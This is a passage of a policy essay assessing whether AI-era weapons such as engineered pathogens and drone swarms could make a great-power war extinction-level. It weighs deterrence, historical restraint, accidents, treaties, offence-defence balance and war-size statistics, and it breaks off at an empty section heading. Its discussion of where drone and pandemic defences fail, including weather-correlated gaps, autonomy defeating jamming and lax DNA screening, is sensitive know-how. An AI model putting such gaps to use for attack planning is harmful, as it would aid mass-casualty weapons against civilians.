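A pathogen or a drone swarm can cause mass deaths only if a government builds it and someone then uses it or loses control of it. Sceptics think governments have little reason to build such weapons and almost none to use them. In the first section's chain from weapon to extinction, they put the chance of large-scale use close to zero, and some also doubt that anyone would build the weapons.

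### Why a worse weapon would win nothing

Governments fight for territory, security or political control, and a weapon that also kills the attacker's own people secures none of these. Martin, whose "60 Second War" depends on such weapons, calls an untargeted pathogen that could threaten human extinction "tactically useless". He points out that China, unlike Nazi Germany, has not set out to exterminate populations. If China or the United States used a universally condemned weapon, he would expect limited use, like Ukraine's use of cluster munitions.

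Sceptics also argue that nuclear weapons already do the job. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that a state able to destroy its enemy's cities gains little from being able to destroy them several times over. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, later argued that even a small nuclear force deters if some of it would survive an attack. A simple formula shows what this assumes:

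attacker's expected loss = p × D

Deterrence depends on the chance that the victim retaliates successfully and on the damage if it does. A weapon worse than nuclear ones increases the damage. Sceptics claim that once leaders expect to lose most of their cities, the prospect of greater damage adds very little to their fear. A state that wants to deter better should therefore make successful retaliation more likely, for example by hiding missiles in submarines.

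The nuclear powers' behavior mostly fits this view. In 1954 Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, but the United States never built it. By 1980 the country had more warheads than in 1960 but less than half the total explosive power, because accurate missiles can destroy their targets with smaller warheads. China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands. Its recent expansion to about 620 suggests that its leaders no longer think a small force is enough, but they are adding more of a weapon they already had.

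The last part of the argument is that leaders would stop a war before it destroyed them. Both sides lose by fighting on, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 1999 and for four days in May 2025, and both times they stopped far short of nuclear use. These were small wars, though, and no two nuclear powers have fought a large one.

### What states have done with gas, germs and nuclear weapons

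Building a weapon, threatening to use it and using it are separate decisions, and the historical record is different for each.

| Weapon | Built? | Openly threatened? | Used in war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, First World War | Yes, by both sides | No | Yes, by both sides |
| Poison gas in Europe, Second World War | Yes, by the major powers | Yes, as retaliation | Not on the battlefield to any large extent |
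| Japanese gas and germ weapons, 1937–1945 | Yes | No | Yes, against China, which could not reply in kind |
| US biological weapons, until 1969 | Yes | No | No confirmed use |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, in secret | No | No confirmed use |
| Iraqi biological weapons, 1991 | Yes, in secret | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, by nine states today | Yes, often | Only in 1945, against a country that had none |

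States have often built terrible weapons, but since 1918 they have hardly ever used them against an enemy that could retaliate in kind. Sceptics most often cite the Second World War. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler did not use them on the battlefield even as his regime collapsed. His advisers had told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too. When Winston Churchill asked his planners in July 1944 to study gas attacks on Germany, they advised against them, partly because Germany would retaliate.

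This restraint was narrow, because leaders on both sides were still willing to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in extermination camps, many of them with gas. The Allies burned whole cities, and one American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people. Both sides had gas, and masks partly protected troops against it, so they gave up little by not using it against each other.

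The First World War is the main counterexample. Germany made the first large gas attack in April 1915 against troops who had no gas ready, and Britain responded with its own gas attack five months later. The United States was also the only nuclear power when it bombed Hiroshima. States may therefore be most tempted to use a new weapon when their enemy lacks it, and a technology explosion would make that situation more common. However, a great power attacked today could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the victims in 1915 and 1945 did not have.

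### One superpower stopped and the other did not

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological weapons, and that by developing them the United States would only show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

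The decision is strong evidence that a great power can conclude that such a weapon is not worth having. But it was a fairly easy decision, because most of the American agents did not spread readily between people and the armed forces doubted their usefulness.

The Soviet Union also had a nuclear deterrent, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons. Some Soviet officials reportedly thought the American renunciation was a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme, described plans to use smallpox and plague against distant enemy cities in an all-out war, although outsiders cannot fully check his account.

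Martin cites the Soviet case to show that countries may invest for a long time in weapons of ambiguous military value. We think this refutes the claim that nuclear powers would not build such weapons. It is much weaker evidence that they would use them, since the Soviet Union collapsed without any confirmed use. It is also not a good example of deterrence. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, has pointed out that these programmes rely on secrecy, and a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

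### Doomsday deterrents

A state might have a better reason to build something worse if it feared losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is a fall in p in the formula above. Suppose AI helps one country find its rival's submarines and shoot down most of the rival's missiles. The rival could try to restore deterrence with a weapon that doesn't need missiles and that a first strike couldn't reliably destroy, such as a contagious pathogen.

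In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, considered an extreme case. He imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union crossed a specified line. It would be frightening, relatively cheap and hard for an enemy to doubt. Kahn still rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone. Hardly any of the officials and scientists he asked wanted one.

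States that feared losing their ability to retaliate have so far found nuclear solutions. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed its leaders. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new ways to deliver nuclear warheads, including a long-range underwater drone, and described them as a response to American missile defence. A state in this position can also build more missiles. If it fires 1,000 warheads and defences stop 99% of them, ten still arrive, and the prospect of losing ten cities would deter almost any government.

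This reply is therefore a good reason to expect some states to build doomsday weapons, but only if AI makes nuclear retaliation nearly worthless. Martin himself says that the complete erosion of mutual deterrence "needs more justification". If that erosion did happen, the reply would be strong, and it would apply to using the weapons as well as building them, because a deterrent works by convincing the enemy that someone, or some machine, would carry out the threat. Arrangements that make the threat more convincing also make it more likely that a false alarm would lead to deaths.

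### Protecting one's own side

The sceptics assume that a pathogen would spread back to the country that released it. A government could try to avoid this by vaccinating its own people first, or by developing a pathogen that mostly harms other populations. Martin lists better targeting as something AI might offer, and he thinks deliberate use is plausible only if the weapon can be targeted.

Protecting a whole population by vaccination would be difficult. If a government reached 90% of its people with a vaccine that protected 95% of recipients, about 14.5% would remain unprotected, or roughly 49 million people in the United States or 200 million in China. Vaccinated neighbours would shield some of them, but the pathogen might also evolve to escape the vaccine. A campaign on this scale would involve so many doctors and factories that a rival would probably notice and could investigate. A government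 might vaccinate only its army and leaders, but it would then have to accept losing its economy and most of its population.

These obstacles would shrink if AI made vaccines much faster to design and produce. But a weapon that spares one large, vaccinated country, though more likely to be used than one that spares nobody, is less likely to kill everyone. The reply therefore supports the claim that a biological war could kill more people than a nuclear one more strongly than it supports the claim that a biological war would cause extinction.

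### Accidents

A weapon can be released by accident even if nobody sees any advantage in using it. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. The leak injured hundreds and killed dozens. Many scientists think the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to strains from the 1950s.

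Small annual risks of an accident add up over decades. Suppose a secret programme with a highly contagious agent has a 0.1% chance each year of accidentally starting a pandemic. Over 30 years the chance is about 3%, or about 11% with four such programmes. These numbers are invented, but both totals are much larger than the 0.6% chance of deliberate use that follows from the first section's illustrative figures (a 30% chance of war and a 2% chance of use in that war).

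The strategic argument does not rule out accidental release, because it is about what leaders would choose. For biological weapons, we think this is the strongest reply to the argument. It is less persuasive as a reason to expect extinction, because an accident would probably start in one place, with an agent still under development, and the government responsible would want to stop the outbreak. An accident could also happen without a war, so this reply supports the claim that these weapons are dangerous to possess more than the claim that they would make a great-power war deadlier.

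### Leaders who expect to lose

The claim that leaders will stop a ruinous war assumes that their interests match their country's. A leader who expects prison or execution after a defeat may prefer to fight on, even when this is terrible for everyone else. The political scientist Hein Goemans found this pattern in Germany during the First World War. Its rulers feared a revolution if they gained nothing from the war, so they raised their demands as their prospects got worse.

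In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that making their weapons more autonomous brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that refusing brings a 99% chance of losing the war. If these leaders see defeat as the end of everything they value, they may accept a 10% risk of human extinction.

How widely this argument applies depends on how bad defeat is. Say extinction has a value of 0, victory a value of 1, and defeat a value of v. The gamble is assumed to bring either victory or extinction, which favours gambling. If r is the risk of extinction, the gamble is worth 1 − r and holding back is worth 0.99v + 0.01, so a leader should gamble only if v is below (0.99 − r)/0.99.

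| Risk that the gamble ends in extinction | A leader gambles if defeat is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

At a 10% risk of extinction, even a leader who thinks defeat is four-fifths as good as victory would take the gamble. At 90%, only a leader who thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction would. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the first kind of choice, in which the danger is a side effect that might never happen. Releasing an uncontrollable pathogen is much closer to the last row. It would also be a poor way to win, because an epidemic takes weeks or months to weaken an enemy that can launch missiles in minutes.

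The argument explains well why states might build risky systems or hand control to them, but it gives little reason to expect that a state would deliberately release a doomsday weapon. Some leaders, however, might consider surviving a defeat worth almost nothing. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, helped to obstruct the order. Subordinates who hope to survive the war are a safeguard against such a leader, but automated weapons would weaken that safeguard because the leader would need fewer people to obey.

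### Do precise weapons save lives?

Some sceptics go further and expect AI to make war less deadly. An army that can find and hit exactly the right targets doesn't need to flatten a city, and machines that fight one another could decide a war with few human deaths.

Greater accuracy has lowered the number of deaths per target. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. About a third of the weapons NATO used were guided. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed some 200 times as many people in one night, but most of that difference arose because the bombers were sent to burn the city, which NATO was trying to avoid doing in Yugoslavia.

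Accuracy doesn't limit how many targets an army attacks. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that the military used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while an AI system had produced 100 in a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths since the war began in October 2023. The ministry's total does not separate fighters from civilians, and many of the bombs Israel dropped early in the war were unguided, so we can't attribute the toll to precision or to AI. But the war does show that a military with very accurate weapons and automated target-finding can still fight an extremely deadly war.

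Ukraine is closer to the kind of war the sceptics have in mind. First-person-view drones are among the most precise weapons ever used in large numbers, because the pilot usually sees the victim through a camera. Yet drones cause most of the casualties in a war that has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. In January 2025, United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. Attackers can use precise weapons to hunt civilians as well as to spare them.

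On this evidence, precise weapons would probably reduce deaths in a war between governments that both wanted to limit the killing. But great powers also have nuclear forces to protect, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, argued in 2017 that better accuracy and sensors were making such forces easier to destroy. If so, the same weapons that spare cities could make a state fear losing its ability to retaliate, and that fear is the best reason anyone has given for building a doomsday deterrent.

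### Autonomous weapons and the law

Treaties could support the sceptics' case by helping restraint last even when a leader is tempted to abandon it. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue the talks for two more years.

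Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, under the new mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations.

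The countries that matter most for a great-power war were among the opponents of binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the proposal failed.

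Some observers want to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty would put moral pressure on the great powers without binding them.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that armies using autonomous weapons must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. A drone attack meant to kill a city's population would therefore be a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would matter more here because it would make it harder for a government to build up the necessary drones and software as if they were ordinary military equipment.

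### Biological and nuclear treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans the weapons completely but has no inspectors. Negotiations on verifying compliance collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. According to the United Nations (2026), its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures".

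The group came close to agreeing on a report in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) gives an official count that put 93.5% of the text in the two most settled categories. Members had approved almost all of the section on verification, but that section only lists what future discussions might cover. Full agreement on the report would therefore still leave the convention without inspections.

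The group has five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal. Individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It might provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks, but it would not reveal a secret programme before an attack.

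Suspicions about weapons programs are hard to settle without verification. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 laboratories worldwide and using AI to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documented evidence. Such claims may be propaganda, but a government that believes its own claims has a motive to build the weapons it thinks its rival has.

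Nuclear limits have weakened too. After New START expired on 5 February 2026, American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva. TAG24's *US holds nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* quotes China's ambassador as saying it was not "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks, because its arsenal is so much smaller.

AI may make all of these agreements harder to rely on. Martin suggests that shorter development times could make leaders more confident that they could evade the ban on biological weapons. A government that needs ten years to build a weapon has to start cheating long before a war, which gives its rivals years to catch it, but one that needs only a few months can obey the treaty until a crisis begins.

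## Whether defences could keep pace

If governments do use such weapons, the death toll will depend heavily on whether people can protect themselves. The alarming scenarios for both drones and pathogens assume that attack will stay cheaper than defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, describes a drone swarm as currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. It cites *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which is more cautious.

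### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is the cost and difficulty of attacking relative to defending. Analysts often express it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

One of their models is an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack. Suppose each point has room for 1,000 troops per side, and each defender costs the attacker two soldiers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker packs as many points as it can fill. Their formula then gives these results:

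| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first, because the defender's line is thin everywhere and a larger force can break it in more places. With further growth the advantage shifts to the defender, who has enough troops to hold every point. The same thing happens when two sides search software for security flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker will have about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have about 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9.

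Defence wins in the end only if the defender can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a wall. They use a standard formula for missiles fired at a ship:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship's defenders share their interceptors equally among the attacking missiles. Each interceptor has a fixed chance of destroying its missile, and each missile that isn't stopped has a fixed chance of hitting the ship. If both sides double their numbers, each missile still faces the same number of interceptors, so the number of hits doubles on average. Growth on both sides therefore keeps favouring the attacker.

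Full coverage might be easier to achieve with defensive drones, which could hover around a target, coordinate closely, and stop several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe, discussing the defence of a single target such as a group of warships, call this outcome "plausible but far from certain". They left pathogens to future work.

### Two layers of defence against 10,000 drones

If 10,000 drones attack and one layer of defence stops 90% of them, 1,000 get through. A second layer that stops 90% of those leaves 100, and a third leaves 10. On this arithmetic, three imperfect layers together stop 99.9% of the drones.

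A second layer of defence adds its full protection only if it is independent of the first, meaning that it works as well against the drones the first layer missed as against any others. Usually it doesn't, because the drones that survive the first layer are the fastest or those that flew low. If both layers depend on the same radar, a drone the radar cannot detect will pass both, and the second layer may add almost nothing.

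Bad weather can have a similar effect. Suppose each layer stops 95% of drones on clear nights and 45% on foggy ones, and one night in ten is foggy. Each layer still stops 90% on average. But of 10,000 drones, 25 get through both layers on a clear night and 3,025 on a foggy one. That averages 325, compared with 100 if each layer stopped 90% every night. An attacker who can wait for fog can get far more drones through than the average.

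Ukraine has this problem. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* lists weather, the intensity of attacks and a shortage of missiles as reasons for worse results, and each of these can weaken several layers on the same night. (Fog also makes things harder for the Russians, according to Ukraine's air force.)

Defenders can also run out of interceptors. If a defender has 10,000 interceptors that each work 90% of the time, 1,000 drones get through in an attack of 10,000, and 11,000 get through in an attack of 20,000. Doubling the attack therefore produces eleven times as many hits. Russia uses cheap decoys to use up interceptors, and they make up about a third of its mass attacks.

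### Interception rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether defences could keep pace, although nearly all the figures come from Ukraine's government and armed forces, and outsiders can't check them.

In 2025, record waves of Iranian-designed Shaheds overwhelmed Ukraine's missile-based defences. Interception rates fell during the year, then recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). In May, Ukraine stopped 92% of 8,150 long-range drones but only 53% of 211 missiles, according to *"Шахед" – вундерваффе* (UNIAN news agency, 2026).

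Russia responded with a faster, jet-powered drone. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to see the change coming. By September Ukraine was stopping 55% of the jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). The rate rose to 66% in October (UA.News, 2026, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*) and 77.4% in the last full week of November, when Ukraine also stopped 91% of the slower drones and decoys (UNN, *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*).

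These percentages make setbacks look smaller than they are. When the interception rate fell from 92% in May to 75% in October, the number of drones that reached Ukraine's cities and power stations more than doubled, from 674 to 1,614, even though Russia launched fewer drones in October (6,473). The true increase was probably larger, because the May total includes decoys and the October total apparently doesn't.

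Ukraine also reports good results against smaller drones near the front. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) gives a success rate of 91% for 7,947 drones of two types, but the figure covers only seven days, and Ukraine did not say how it stopped the drones.

The advantage has therefore shifted between attackers and defenders several times in two years. This is evidence that drones do not permanently favour the attacker, but defenders took months to recover each time, and people died in the meantime. A mass attack designed to kill a city's population might last only a day, too short a time for defenders to adapt.

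### What it costs to stop a drone

A Patriot missile costs over $3 million and a Shahed drone as little as $35,000, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot costs the defender about 85 times what the attacker spent. A rich country can afford this for a short time. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help.

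Ukraine uses interceptor drones to hit Russian drones. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts the interceptors' price at $3,000 to $5,000 each and their success rate at over 60%. It reports that they flew about 6,300 missions in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about four missions for each drone destroyed. At $4,000 per interceptor, stopping a drone costs about $6,700 based on the 60% success rate. Based on the February figures, it costs at most $16,800, assuming that every mission uses up an interceptor.

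| Attacking drone | Price | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar, at 60% success | The same, at 4.2 interceptors per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed | $35,000 | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Basic Molniya, a front-line attack drone | $1,500 | $4.40 | $11 |
| Small first-person-view drone | $500 | $13 | $34 |

Defending against Shaheds has become cheaper than attacking with them. But the same interceptors would cost far more than the small drones in the most alarming scenarios, so a defender would need something cheaper, such as nets, guns or jamming. The table also leaves out crews and radar, and a Ukrainian drone commander told Military Times that his unit most needs better radar.

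Faster drones change the cost of defence again. Stopping one jet-powered drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save $25,000*.

It can make sense to spend $3 million to save a power station or a hundred lives, even if the attacking weapon cost far less. Cost ratios matter when an attacker can keep firing until the defender runs out of money or missiles. In a November interview covered by UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones, but there is a severe shortage* (2026), President Zelensky described a severe shortage of the Patriot missiles Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles.

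### Guarding a base and guarding a city

An air base is easier to defend than a city because it is small, its commanders can clear the ground around it, and everyone inside can train for an attack. A city 30 kilometres across has ten times the perimeter and a hundred times the area of a base 3 kilometres across. Its defenders also have to avoid shooting towards homes.

In *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, Choussat argues that existing defences would struggle to cover a city. Jamming has been the most important defence in Ukraine, but it works by cutting a drone off from its pilot or its satellite navigation, and a fully autonomous drone may need neither. Buildings block the line of sight of radar and guns, and shield drones from weapons that disable electronics. Nets protect roads and some towns near the front, but they must be in place before an attack.

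Drones in a true swarm have to communicate with one another, which gives the swarm a weakness that independent drones lack. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* describes swarms as vulnerable to information countermeasures such as jamming. An attacker could avoid this by giving up coordination, but the drones would then waste effort by attacking the same targets.

The attacker also chooses which city to strike. A government could surround its capital with several layers of defence and still leave hundreds of towns with none, much like the thin front in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. This seems to us the best reason to expect drones to favour attackers for some time when the targets are civilians.

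Even so, defences would make killing on a nuclear scale much more expensive. If each drone cost $500 and each one that got through killed one person, matching the 360 million immediate deaths in the largest modelled nuclear war would cost $1.8 trillion against defences that stopped 90% of drones, and $18 trillion against defences that stopped 99%. But the defender would need that protection nearly everywhere, and few countries protect even their major cities this well.

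### Amodei's claim that biology favours the attacker

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that biological defence will lag behind attack. A pathogen spreads on its own, but defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, he writes, "much of the damage will be done before a response is possible".

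If each case of a disease infects three other people and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about 3.5 billion in 100 days. Real growth would slow before then, but a defence that arrives after three months would be too late for most people.

Amodei concludes that defence will have to rely mainly on prevention, such as safeguards on AI models and laws that require companies to screen DNA orders. He is writing mostly about terrorists and lone attackers. These measures would hardly restrain a government with its own laboratories, so his argument is more worrying for a great-power war. He allows that better technology could shift the balance towards defence, and he wants companies to use AI to help achieve this.

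### How far transmission has to fall

Defenders don't have to prevent every infection. If protective measures block a share c of transmission, each case infects R × (1 − c) other people instead of R. The outbreak shrinks once this falls below 1, which happens when

c > 1 − 1/R

With an R of 3, defenders have to cut transmission by more than 67% to make an outbreak shrink, and with an R of 10, by more than 90%. Small differences near the threshold have large effects. If R is 3 and an outbreak starts with 1,000 new cases, blocking 60% of transmission leads to about 6,200 new cases in the tenth round of infection after that, while blocking 70% leads to about 350.

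Below the threshold, a pathogen dies out even though the protection has gaps. Defenders against drones lack this advantage, since every drone that gets through can still kill. But the formula assumes that people catch the disease from one another, so it would not apply to mirror bacteria that lived in the soil.

Several modest measures can reach the threshold together. If respirators halve transmission, cleaner indoor air removes 40% of what remains, and isolating the sick removes 30% of the rest, the total reduction is 79%, which is enough to stop a disease with an R of 3 but not one with an R of 10. As with drones, however, the measures may all fail in the same places. At home, people take off their respirators, have no special lamps, and live beside the sick. If a quarter of transmission happens at home and none of the measures reduces it, the total reduction is only 59%, and a disease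 with an R of 3 keeps spreading.

### Which pandemic defences are ready

| Defence | Readiness in 2026 | Main problem in a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Works now, but stockpiles are small | Imports may stop |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Works in test rooms, but few buildings have it | Needs electricity and prior installation |
| Early detection | Good for known pathogens, patchy for new ones | Governments may hide outbreaks |
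| DNA-synthesis screening | Patchy, and voluntary for many companies | States can make their own DNA |
| Fast vaccines | Quick to design, slow to test and distribute | Factories and transport may be targets |

Protective equipment looks like the most valuable defence to us because it works against almost any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified. A well-fitted standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles. The weak point is supply, since the US national stockpile had about 12 million N95s in early 2020, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. China made about half of the world's masks at the time, so a war with China would cut the US off from a major supplier.

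Governments could supply reusable respirators in advance at a reasonable cost. If each costs $30, one for every person alive would cost about $250 billion, or 9% of a year's world military spending. Supplying only the people who run water, power, food and hospitals would cost far less and might prevent a wider collapse.

Far-ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air, and its wavelength is short enough that the outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) found that five lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4%. There is much less evidence on how far the lamps reduce infections in ordinary buildings. The lamps also need a working power grid, and Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid throughout its war there.

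Early detection helps by making other defences more effective. If each infected person infects three others, detecting an outbreak two rounds of infection earlier means facing a ninth as many new cases. Many countries test wastewater for known viruses, but few routinely sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new one. War would also make governments more secretive. In 1918 the countries fighting the First World War censored news of influenza, and the disease became known as Spanish flu partly because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it.

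Screening orders is meant to stop DNA manufacturers from supplying dangerous sequences. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no US federal rule requires screening.

Vaccines might end a pandemic, but they would come late. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until 18 December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Nobody has done this for a new pathogen. In August 2025 the US health department began cancelling 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to redesign.

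Slowing the disease makes that delay much less dangerous. In the 100-day example above, halving transmission cuts cases from 3.5 billion to about 3,300. So masks and cleaner air could be very useful even if they never reached the threshold, as long as they were in place at the start.

### Whether AI would speed up defence too

The strongest reply to Amodei is that AI would also help defenders, perhaps more than attackers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Much of that progress would be in vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

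Defenders also have an advantage in testing. Engineers can use harmless particles to measure how well a filter or lamp works, then publish the results and improve the design. The makers of a pandemic weapon can't safely do the same. If AI is most useful where researchers can test ideas quickly, it should improve air-cleaning equipment faster than it improves pandemic weapons. Automated factories could then make the equipment in huge numbers.

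We find this argument convincing about what defence could eventually achieve, but less convincing about how soon. An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of eleven months. Most of the delay came from trials, approval and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US regulatory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. AI might shorten trials or help factories start faster, but governments would have to allow it, and people would still have to install lamps in millions of buildings.

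A dangerous period is likely if AI speeds up weapons research before governments have put new defences in place. How long it lasts depends more on how early governments start buying and installing equipment than on how capable the AI is.

### What would show defence gaining or losing

The most informative number for drone defence is the full cost of stopping a small autonomous drone, including misses, radar and crews. If it fell below the price of the drone, the main argument that attack is cheaper than defence would no longer hold. It would also be a good sign if defenders protected a whole city district in a realistic exercise without relying on jamming. It would be a bad sign if Ukraine's interception rate stayed the same while the number of drones getting through kept rising, or if each new Russian model took longer to counter than the last. Zelensky says Russian documents show plans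 to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027, so defences may soon face another test.

Defence against pathogens would be gaining if a large country gave its essential workers respirators before any emergency, if trials showed that far-ultraviolet lamps reduce infections in schools or hospitals, or if wastewater sequencing found a new virus before doctors did. A vaccine that reached millions of people within 100 days of an outbreak would be the clearest evidence against Amodei's claim. Defence is losing if tests show AI models giving expert weapons-makers more and more help while stockpiles stay small and vaccine approval still takes most of a year.

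## Whether such a war could kill everyone

If defences failed, several of these weapons might kill hundreds of millions of people, and some might kill billions. Killing everyone would be harder, because the last survivors would be the people hardest to reach, on remote islands, in shelters, or in countries that nobody had a reason to attack. Some researchers have tried to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war from the sizes of past wars.

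### Extrapolating from past wars

The Correlates of War project, a database that many political scientists use, lists 95 wars between states since 1816. According to 80,000 Hours, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the mean is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. Almost 17 million people died in battle in the Second World War, more than half of all the battle deaths in the database. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning extreme cases are rare but account for most of the total.

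The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted one kind of heavy-tailed curve, a power law, to these wars. It gives the chance that a war kills at least x people in battle:

P(at least x) = (x / 1,000)^−(α − 1)

A conflict counts as a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths, and α determines how quickly larger wars become rarer. An α of about 1.51 reproduces Braumoeller's results. With that value, wars at least ten times as large are about 3.2 times rarer, whatever size you start from. In the model, a war that has killed 800 million people is therefore as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8,000 is to reach 80,000.

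For 8 billion deaths, the model gives any war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. The chance that at least one of n wars does so is

1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^n

Wars between states have broken out about once every two years. At that rate, the next 30 years would bring 15 wars and a risk of about 0.5%, and the next century would bring 50 wars and a risk of about 1.5%. In the model, a border clash between two small countries is as likely to grow as a war between the United States and China.

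### Problems with the extrapolation

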